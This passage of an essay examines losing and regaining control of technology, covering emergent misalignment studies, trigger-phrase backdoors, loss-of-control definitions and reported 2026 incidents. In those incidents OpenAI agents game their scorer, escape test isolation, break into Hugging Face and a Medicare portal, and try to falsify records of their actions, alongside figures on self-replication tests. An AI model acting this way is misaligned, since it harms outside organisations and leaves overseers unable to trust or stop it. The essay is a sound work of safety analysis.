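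Matthias argued that learning machines fit neither case. One of his examples was an office building's lift system that learns from traffic where to send its cars. If it leaves somebody waiting for half an hour, the delay comes from a rule that the engineers did not write and the building's manager cannot read. If the system learns by trial and error while in use, the mistake need not even be a fault, because the system learns by making mistakes. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such a machine to deserve the blame, and that society must either give these machines up or accept a gap in responsibility.

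Deborah Johnson replied in 2015 that nothing about the machines makes the gap inevitable. People decide how much to test a machine, whether to use it and who will be responsible for it, and they could refuse to accept a machine that no one is responsible for.

Daniel Tigard went further in 2021 and denied that technology creates such a gap. He pointed out that holding somebody responsible can mean thinking an action reflects badly on their character, wanting an explanation, or wanting somebody to put things right. A company can owe its customers an explanation and compensation even if no employee deserves blame. Tigard thought these practices could extend in some ways to the machines themselves, for example when people correct them.

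A small Canadian case supports the two critics. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a discount for bereaved travellers after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The airline had not foreseen that particular answer, but it had chosen to put a chatbot on its website and knew that chatbots make mistakes. Courts have long held the keepers of dangerous animals liable on similar grounds.

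Matthias could answer that such rules decide who pays without finding anybody at fault. The bigger difficulty for control is that paying for harm nobody foresaw doesn't help developers predict the next case. Liability gives a company a reason to test its machines more carefully, and it works best when the harm is small enough for the company to pay for.

### Engineers who want surprises

Matthias treated unpredictability as a side effect that makers would avoid if they could. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, writing about nanotechnology in the 2000s, noticed that some engineers were seeking it. Wiener and, four years later, Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, had used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who starts a broom carrying water and cannot make it stop. The apprentice loses control through carelessness, but Dupuy expected future engineers to give it up on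 purpose. They would set off complex processes to see what came out, and would count a surprising result as a success. He found the same attitude in Kevin Kelly, who had written that a technology's power is proportional to how far it is out of control.

Machine learning fits this description quite well. In March 2016, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose once in 10,000 times. Its developers were delighted, because they wanted the program to find moves they could not have thought of themselves.

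Developers of a Go program may want it to make surprising moves, and the worst such a move can do is lose the game. Makers of general-purpose models want something broader. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper, begins by saying that part of the promise of language models is that they can solve problems "their creators did not anticipate". To do this, a model has to apply what it learned in training to situations its makers never considered, and they cannot easily tell beforehand which parts of that learning it will apply.

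### Trained on bad code

The rest of that OpenAI paper is about models learning behavior that nobody meant to teach them. In February 2025 Jan Betley, of the research group Truthful AI in Berkeley, and colleagues reported that a model trained to write insecure computer code began to give malicious answers about other subjects, which they called emergent misalignment.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The results appeared in Nature in January 2026. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as the researchers had trained it to do, laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA* reports.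 But it also gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was 50 percent, according to Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*. Asked for three philosophical thoughts, one fine-tuned model replied that AIs are superior and should enslave humans, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports.

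The 20 percent figure overstates how often this happens. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that it comes from eight questions the researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

In one control, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so further training alone was not the cause. In another, the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was just as flawed, but the trained model stayed well behaved on other subjects. The effect seems to depend on the assistant harming a user who had asked for help.

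Betley's group found the effect by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, who leads the group, said these researchers found the real results highly surprising. This is unusually good evidence that experts had not foreseen the effect, because people who already know a result tend to think they expected it.

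### How far the effect extends

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct and incorrect answers with the help of GPT-4o. Training on the incorrect answers caused misalignment in every field, while training on the correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained to give bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones, so people who check training data by reading it may miss harmful examples.

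The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives only a score for each. Here the scores rewarded wrong answers. Because a score contains so little information, Wang and colleagues thought the model might be using a concept of bad behaviour that it already had.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect in four smaller models whose weights anyone can download. The table shows the percentage of answers that were misaligned after training on subtly harmful advice. A typical test had 240 answers.

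| Model | Medical advice | Legal advice | Security advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 24 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21 | 21 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28 | 17 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35 | 25 | 27 |

No model trained on good advice from the same fields gave misaligned answers more than 0.42 percent of the time.

Schreiber and Goldstein got a much weaker result with insecure code. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 downloadable models showed it in both training runs. Those two were large, with more than 200 billion weights each. Across all 13 models, the effect correlated with size at $r = 0.67$, so size accounts for a little under half of the variation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern, reporting that alignment fell in large models from four families after insecure-code training.

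The two sets of results are probably compatible, because Vetter and colleagues used harmful advice, which had a stronger effect than insecure code in OpenAI's experiments too. But the difference shows how hard it still is to predict these effects, since a developer who tested a small model on insecure code might reasonably have concluded that the danger did not exist.

### An explanation after the fact

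The leading explanation is that a language model learns from its original training text how many kinds of people talk, including villains, and that fine-tuning can make one of these characters, or personas, more prominent. A simple calculation shows how narrow examples could have a broad effect. Let $O_0$ be the odds, before fine-tuning, that an answer comes from a malicious character and not a helpful one. If each example is $k$ times as likely to come from the malicious character, then after $n$ examples the odds are

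$$O_n = O_0\, k^n$$

Suppose the odds of a malicious character rather than a helpful one start at one in a million, and each insecure answer is twice as likely from the malicious character. Twenty examples make the two about equally likely. When the user has asked for insecure code for a class, a helpful character would supply it too, so each answer is about as likely from either character and the odds barely change.

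Training is not literally a calculation of this kind, and the numbers are invented. An incompetent programmer would also write insecure code, so the formula does not explain why the models became malicious instead of clumsy. Someone with this explanation in 2024 could have suspected that something would go wrong but would have had trouble predicting what.

Wang and colleagues found direct evidence for personas. They broke a model's internal activity into millions of separate patterns, called features, and compared these before and after fine-tuning. One "toxic persona" feature stood out. Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced the misalignment. Vetter and colleagues got up to 62 percent misaligned answers by strengthening a single feature, while strengthening features picked at random from the same group had almost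 no effect.

The explanation is incomplete, however. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but it did when a model first rewrote the same material as questions and answers. They call the mechanism "poorly understood".

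### Late knowledge and cheap repairs

Emergent misalignment surprised researchers with the kind of behavior it produced, but they did not lose control of the models. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code by fine-tuning the model on 200 good examples. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, so stopping the training early often prevented the problem. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, a model stopped early could keep at least 90 percent of the skill. They concluded that the effect is an avoidable result of too much training.

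Developers can avoid this misbehavior if they know to look for it. Researchers found the right moment to stop training by repeatedly comparing each model with a twin trained on secure code, but nobody would have made those comparisons before 2025. Betley's group also trained a version that misbehaved only when a trigger phrase appeared in the question, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

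Researchers are getting better at anticipating the effect. OpenAI's toxic persona feature sometimes became active before ordinary tests showed any misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that they could use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The effect was unforeseen in 2024, but it could have been foreseen, since anyone with a few thousand examples and access to OpenAI's fine-tuning service could have discovered it.

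Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that models can pick up traits from data produced by other models, even when the data contain no mention of those traits. In one experiment, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model, trained on those numbers, developed the same preference. This worked mainly when both had started as the same model. Nobody could have foreseen the result by reading the training data, because it contained only numbers.

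### Too early to know, too late to change

Researchers caught these surprises in experiments, where they were easy to correct. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, argued that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy has adapted to it and changing it has become slow and expensive. His first example was the car. In the early 1900s, a British Royal Commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from unpaved roads.

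Because Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this problem, he wanted decision-makers to assume they would be wrong and to choose technologies that let them discover mistakes quickly and correct them easily. That means favouring many small projects over a few huge ones, and keeping an alternative in use even when it is less efficient. This is also good advice about learning machines. For example, a hospital can switch off its software if it has kept its staff able to work without it.

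Some critics think Collingridge exaggerated how little people can know early on. Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt argued in 2010 that researchers and their funders already have purposes in mind, which others can examine before there is a product. Collingridge's own example of leaded petrol supports them. In 1925, two years after it went on sale, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that it would poison the public slowly and unnoticed. Engines and refineries had hardly begun to depend on it at the time. People had been warned about leaded petrol, as they were about Fleming's penicillin, but industry and government went ahead with it anyway.

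The same case shows that a deeply entrenched technology need not be permanent. Refiners and car makers eventually adapted, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. Collingridge claimed only that late change was difficult, and the delay of almost a century is consistent with that.

In 2019, Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek added that a technology can change what people count as harm, whereas Collingridge had assumed that people would recognise harm when they saw it. In online comments about Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera, they found people reworking their ideas of privacy as they discussed the device. This is close to Winner's reverse adaptation, and it means later knowledge is not always a better guide than early intuition.

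A company can replace a learning model overnight, so such software seems to escape the dilemma, but users may resist the change. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update had done well in tests, though some testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In August the company replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, and many users protested because they had grown attached to the old one. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

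## Whether people regain control after losing it

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering model quickly because it knew which model was at fault and ran it on its own computers. People who lose control of something often lack one of these advantages. In 1988 a student lost control of a program he understood because it was running on other people's computers. In 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and OpenAI didn't learn they were responsible until a week later.

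### Three grades of loss

Researchers and governments use "loss of control" for events as different as a deleted database and human extinction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 International AI Safety Report, by experts from many countries, reserved the term for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In one case, an AI programming tool deleted a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. This was a loss of control under the European definition but not under the report's, because regaining control was simple.

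The stricter definition excludes losses of control that people can easily reverse, so it's hard even to ask how often they recover. Stix and colleagues proposed three grades instead. A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. A Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. A Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

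They graded scenarios by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. In 130 works they found 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. A scenario that costs $D$ dollars gets a score of

$$100 \times \frac{\log_{10} D}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

Human extinction, valued at 550 trillion dollars, scores 100. The boundary between a Deviation and a Bounded loss is 62, or about 1.4 billion dollars, a figure adapted from an American government threshold for national emergencies.

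They used the same dollar estimate for both scales, a weakness they partly acknowledge, so the graph can't represent harm that is mild but permanent, or severe but brief. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios would cost about 30 billion dollars, more than 20 times the threshold. The literature therefore contained hardly any concrete descriptions of small losses of control, the kind that AI companies began to disclose the following year.

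### Whose control?

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) objects that the *Playbook* and most other work on the subject never define control. The paper defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Someone in control must be able to choose and change their goals. They must also be able to keep sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, and have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. If they rely on other people or machines, those helpers' goals must be compatible with their own.

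On this view, people can lose control without a machine gaining it. A court that receives more AI-generated fake evidence than it can check has lost some control over its verdicts, even though the judge has not been replaced. Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is meant and over what. A company can lose control of one test but keep control of its business, and its customers may lose control over something when the company does not.

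Stix and colleagues' *Playbook* grades an event by the damage it does and how hard it is to stop, while Chin and colleagues ask which part of someone's control failed. The *Playbook* leaves out the gradual loss of human influence because its outcome is too uncertain to quantify. Chin and colleagues include it, but their definition is so broad that almost any plan that repeatedly fails could count as a loss of control. The *Playbook* is better for judging how serious an event was, and Chin and colleagues' approach is better for finding out what went wrong.

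The loop of sensing, deciding and intervening is especially useful for comparing recoveries. The time people need to stop a harm is

$$T = T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{act}}$$

If a harm keeps doubling, a day's delay caused by argument lets it grow as much as a day's delay in repair work.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers over the internet, which then connected roughly 60,000 machines. He did not want it to destroy anything or attract attention. When a copy reached a machine that already had one, it was usually supposed to stop. But an administrator could have protected a machine by making it falsely report that it already had a copy, so Morris had the program ignore the report one time in seven.

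Morris expected few extra copies, and he thought people would clear them whenever they restarted a machine, about every week or two. If copies elsewhere contact a machine $c$ times between restarts, it collects about $c/7$ extra copies. Seven contacts leave one extra copy, which hardly matters, but 700 leave a hundred. Each extra copy also contacts other machines, so $c$ keeps rising. Morris had badly underestimated $c$, and within hours computers at universities and military sites were too busy running copies to do anything else.

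Morris noticed the problem the same night. He and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop the program, but the network was so congested that the message arrived too late to help.

Other people were able to bring the Morris worm under control. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere took it apart and circulated repairs within about a day, and most sites had recovered within several days. The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines was little better than a guess. The court that upheld Morris's conviction put the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site. Before the end of the month, the Pentagon's research agency had set up a computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University so that programmers would not have to find one another during the next crisis.

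This was a Deviation by a wide margin. It is also good evidence for Brown and Duguid's claim that networks spread repairs as well as trouble, although here the trouble spread first and blocked the repairs.

### One seaweed, two outcomes

The Mediterranean seaweed that Brown and Duguid mentioned was *Caulerpa taxifolia*, which is used to decorate aquariums. In 1984 a diver found about a square metre of it on the seabed below the Oceanographic Museum in Monaco. A person could have pulled it out in an afternoon. The French biologist Alexandre Meinesz later campaigned for its removal, but scientists and officials spent years arguing over whether it had come from the museum and whether it did any harm.

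By the end of 2000 it had colonised about 131 square kilometres of seabed off six countries, and nobody could have removed it. It covered 131 million times the area of the original patch, having doubled every seven months on average over 16 years.

In June 2000, divers surveying eelgrass found the same seaweed in a lagoon north of San Diego. Crews began work to kill it 17 days later, covering the plants with tarpaulins and putting chlorine underneath. They did the same at a second site in Huntington Harbour. Officials declared it eradicated in 2006, after a campaign that cost more than $7 million. California also banned the sale and possession of the plant.

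The comparison is imperfect because a lagoon is much easier to treat than an open coast. But the Californians also decided much faster, because they had seen what happened in the Mediterranean when people waited, and nobody had to prove again that the plant was dangerous. Merton would recognise this as a prediction that people acted on in time, though it depended on others suffering the harm first.

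From the mid-2000s, the seaweed disappeared from much of the French Mediterranean coast where it had once been dense, and biologists have not settled why. The harm was less permanent than many had feared, but people hadn't regained control of the seaweed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests that used ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Three outside researchers, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, later examined what the agents did. They found that many of the agents involved had received exercises that were impossible to solve as instructed (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). These agents began looking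 for ways to fool the program that scored them.

The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for clues about how the scoring worked. Some agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assignment. Much of the agents' effort went into getting past a check on how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had never put such a check in place.

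Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the permissions it needs. The agents set up their message board with little more than permission to install software packages, which they needed for their work. This is consistent with the advice, because the *Playbook* also tells developers to consider every action a tool makes possible, but it shows how hard it is to consider them all.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents gained access to parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service. They took credentials (passwords and digital keys), copied four private code repositories and read some internal data. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, including the preparations, an average of one every 22 seconds. The only customer content involved was five datasets connected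 with the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

### Who noticed, and who stopped it

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a monitoring system that uses language models to pick out real warnings from routine noise. The company removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no sign that anyone had altered the public models and datasets it hosts.

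It may also have been lucky. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. They think an outside process stopped these agents, but they don't know what it was. So activity had already fallen a lot when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

Some safeguards got in the defenders' way. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the records because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran a downloadable Chinese model on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally have taken days.

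According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI didn't know either, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to ask whether its data was safe.

OpenAI had received several warnings by then. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives the dates:

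- On 26 May agents in a training run reached the internet without permission. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting access it should not have had.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test, and those on call advised that they did not need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. They shut it down, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise how significant the communication between agents was.
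- On 8 July agents got out again through a different flaw.

In Chin and colleagues' terms, OpenAI's sensing worked reasonably well but its decision-making did not. Staff had more than six weeks between the first sign and the attack, but they treated each event as a fault to repair. Wiener had warned about operators who do not know when to press the off switch. In this case, some operators knew something was wrong but judged that they did not need to press it.

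California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a test environment with security flaws, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports. No court has ruled on that claim. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

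OpenAI discovered its own role almost by accident. On 19 July an alarm led its staff to agents that were by then breaking into the company's own research systems. The next day the staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was the attacker when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled the credentials.

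OpenAI stopped the tests the same day and reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything using that family of experimental models. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version that was still running. The company took nine days to find everything it wanted to switch off, even though it had full authority over its own computers.

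Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's response, so this part of the timeline relies on the company's account. Their own findings also have limits. They spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove confidential information from their report, though they say they noted any important removals. The material was far too much for three people to read, so they had AI agents analyse most of it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the researchers say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

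### The Medicare portal

On 30 July Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, disclosed similar incidents of its own. OpenAI had another case in Australia, which involved much less activity than the attack on Hugging Face and took much longer to become public. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on health entered a website with statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It read both public and non-public files, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said nobody believed the agent had reached personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

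OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August while reviewing what its models had done. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister on 1 September and did not mention it, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. On 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, the company emailed a government inbox that staff checked once a day. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office, according to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary committee that the company should have informed those affected much earlier.

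This agent finished long before anyone knew about it, so nobody had to stop it. The harm was slight, but an agent with a more damaging task would have had just as much time. Hugging Face had a security team and automated monitoring, and it caught its intruders within days. The Medicare portal's operators learned of the intrusion from the company whose agent had broken in.

After a rapid review, the Australian government agreed to require AI companies to report such incidents immediately, and to create a regulator that can test models independently and impose penalties. It plans to put these measures into a bill in 2027, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Until such a law passes, companies decide for themselves whether to report incidents.

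### The cases side by side

| What slipped | Who noticed | How long stopping it took | Harm that remained | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A self-copying program, 1988 | Its author and computer operators, within hours | About a day to find repairs, several days to clean up | Lost working time | An emergency response team |
| Seaweed in the Mediterranean, 1984 | A diver, when it covered a square metre | Nobody stopped it | 131 square kilometres of altered seabed by 2000, less later | Bans on its sale |
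| Seaweed in California, 2000 | Divers surveying eelgrass | 17 days to begin, six years to finish | None known | A state ban |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, 2026 | Hugging Face | About two and a half days, then a week to identify the source | Copies of private code and data | A lawsuit, and pauses in training |
| An OpenAI agent at Medicare, 2026 | OpenAI, some seven weeks later | Nobody stopped it | None known | A planned regulator |

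Acting was rarely the slow part, except in the seaweed case. The Mediterranean countries, and OpenAI before July, lost most of their time deciding. In the Medicare case, people were slow to notice the problem and then slow to tell anyone. People can shorten these delays without any breakthrough in AI by requiring companies to report incidents and giving staff clear instructions to stop a test when an alarm goes off.

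There is some evidence that OpenAI has become faster at detecting escapes. In its lawsuit of 16 November, California describes a further escape on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's report on the complaint, OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. If the complaint is accurate, deciding to intervene is still the slowest step.

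### Could AI copy itself out of reach?

In July, OpenAI could end its part of the trouble because the models were running on its own computers. An AI system that had copied itself to machines elsewhere could not be stopped this way, which would revive Joy's original fear in a new form.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a set of tests for the necessary abilities in April 2025. The tests, called RepliBench, contain 86 tasks in 20 groups. They cover obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights, installing the copy on another machine and keeping it running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model needs only about a 7 percent chance per attempt to reach that standard:

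$$1 - (1 - 0.07)^{10} \approx 0.52$$

In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025. It cautioned that the tests are simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. It had also seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously.

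Repeated attempts could make escape much more likely. As a rough illustration, suppose escaping takes four steps, each with a 60 percent chance of success. A single attempt then succeeds 13 percent of the time, but 20 independent attempts give a 94 percent chance that at least one succeeds. In July, hundreds of agents were working at once and sharing what they learned. Real attempts would not be independent, though, because a clumsy one may alert the defenders and ruin the chances of the rest. A copy would also need a computer to run on, and the computer's owner might notice the cost and switch it off.

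The institute's figures are also nearly a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. OpenAI's agents have managed some of the component steps outside a test, including reaching the internet, collecting other people's credentials and running programs on other organisations' machines. They did this to get a better score, and by OpenAI's account the models themselves kept running in its research environment. The July incident is evidence mainly about what models are able to do, rather than what they are inclined to do.

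The International AI Safety Report 2026, published that February, used "loss of control" for situations in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities but not at a level that would allow loss of control, and that experts disagreed about how likely such a loss was. The summer's events are compatible with that conclusion, since people regained control at a modest cost, but they make the description of those signs as "early" seem less reassuring.

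### Lost by the developer, regained by others

One can read the events of 2026 as proof that the worriers were right. OpenAI, a leading company, tested its models in an environment designed to contain them, and they got out repeatedly. The company missed or misjudged several warnings, then failed to recognise its own agents when their victim described them in public. It had lost developer control by any ordinary meaning of the words. Kurzweil's hope that engineers can build in limits beforehand also looks weaker, because these limits failed more than once and the repairs of early July lasted about a day.

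The same record supports Brown and Duguid. Hugging Face ended the attack with its own staff and tools before OpenAI knew about it. Within four months, a state had sued, outside researchers had published an investigation, and Australia had decided to regulate. Society kept control in every known incident, and none came close to the *Playbook*'s threshold for a Bounded loss.

These readings are compatible because they concern different people's control. It is harder to know whether society will keep regaining control as it has in the past, and there are reasons to be cautious about relying on that record.

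The record is incomplete. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. California says OpenAI told state investigators of more than 80 losses of control, 27 of which it had made public. California's figures are untested in court and don't mean that 80 attacks succeeded. But neither count would include a loss that nobody noticed, and the losses people notice are likely to be easier to stop.

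Even a complete record would leave the risk of lasting harm uncertain. If 80 incidents have passed without lasting harm, the chance of it per incident could still be as high as 3.7 percent, by the rule for clean test results. That calculation assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones, which they may not, because the models are changing quickly.

Concealment is the change that would matter most, because people would take longer to notice the problem. Wijk and colleagues found that the July agents put considerable effort into working out how to falsify the records of their own actions, because they believed the scorer would read them. They succeeded in about 7 percent of the transcripts, always on a small scale and in ways that were easy to spot. Better falsification would have misled the investigators as well as the scorer. Hugging Face caught the agents through its own records,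 which were on machines the agents did not fully control. This is a good reason to keep such records where no agent can reach them.

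## Whether unknown consequences are a reason for restraint

A record of recoveries covers only the kinds of trouble that people have already had. Many who want to restrain new technologies worry about the kinds nobody has had yet, and they treat this ignorance as a reason to hold back. Their argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can foresee all the consequences of a powerful new technology.
2. Some of those consequences may be catastrophic and irreversible.
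3. People should hold back any technology that may have catastrophic and irreversible consequences.

If all three are true, people should hold back every powerful new technology.

The first premise is true, but it is equally true of canals, tax laws and a decision to build nothing, so it cannot show that one course of action is more dangerous than another. Unforeseen consequences can also be good, as Merton noted, and someone who knows nothing about them has no reason to expect most of them to be bad.

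The second premise depends on what "may" means. It could mean only that nobody has ruled out a catastrophe, which is true of almost anything new, or it could mean that somebody has explained how the catastrophe would happen and has some evidence for the explanation. Joy used both meanings, but his appeal to complexity supports only the weaker one. The argument is stronger when the consequence is no longer unknown, as when he gave a mechanism by describing a virus that copies itself.

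Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which takes no account of how likely the catastrophe is, what people would lose by holding back, or whether holding back is dangerous too.

### Dertouzos and Kurzweil

Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, accepted that nobody can foresee where technology leads and concluded in the MIT Technology Review column *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) that Joy had no basis for relinquishment. In 1963 he and his colleagues built computers that many people could use at once, to spread the cost of a $2 million processor. The Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, was meant to save its military sponsor from buying expensive machines for its contractors. Both projects succeeded instead because they let people share information. Dertouzos added that even in hindsight people can't say whether cars or nuclear power have been good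 for society on balance, yet Joy wanted them to make such judgments in advance.

It is much harder to judge whether cars are good on balance than to identify one thing wrong with them. Yandell Henderson could warn that leaded petrol would poison the public without judging cars as a whole. And if human reason is too weak to show which technologies we should give up, it is also too weak to show that carrying on is wise.

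Dertouzos wanted people to rely on feelings and faith as well as reason, and to be ready to stop "when danger is imminent". He compared this to driving a car, where the advice is sensible. But it would not help against a replicator that doubles every hour, because by the time the danger looked imminent it would be too late to stop.

Kurzweil wrote to the magazine to object, and he and Dertouzos debated the matter in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. Kurzweil called the difficulty of foreseeing a technology's effects irrelevant. He wrote that people do not have to anticipate every use of biotechnology to see the danger in every college laboratory being able to make self-replicating pathogens. This is a good answer, but it defends a different argument from the one about unknown consequences.

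Dertouzos replied that technology is like an axe, which people can use to build a house or behead an enemy. He thought the ratio of good to evil uses matches the ratio of good to evil people, which stays about the same through the ages. Even if he is right about the ratio, the damage from each evil use can grow. Suppose one tool owner in a million is a murderer. Among a million owners, there would be one death if the tool lets the murderer kill one person, as an axe might, and a million deaths if it lets him kill a million.

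Kurzweil and Dertouzos both rejected relinquishment, but for incompatible reasons. Kurzweil was confident he could forecast technology decades ahead, while Dertouzos denied that anyone could.

### Claims that restraint will backfire

Restraint has unknown consequences too. Kurzweil's warning that a ban would drive research underground is a guess about one of them, and it follows a pattern that the economist Albert Hirschman described in his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*. Hirschman studied two centuries of opposition to political and social reform, from the French Revolution to the welfare state, and kept finding the same three arguments. The perversity thesis is that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve, the futility thesis is that it will change nothing, and the jeopardy thesis is that it will endanger something valuable that people already have.

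Joy's critics used all three arguments that Hirschman identified, although he was not writing about technology. Kurzweil's warning is a perversity argument, More's belief that people would never comply is a futility argument, and Brown and Duguid's fear for civil liberties is a jeopardy argument.

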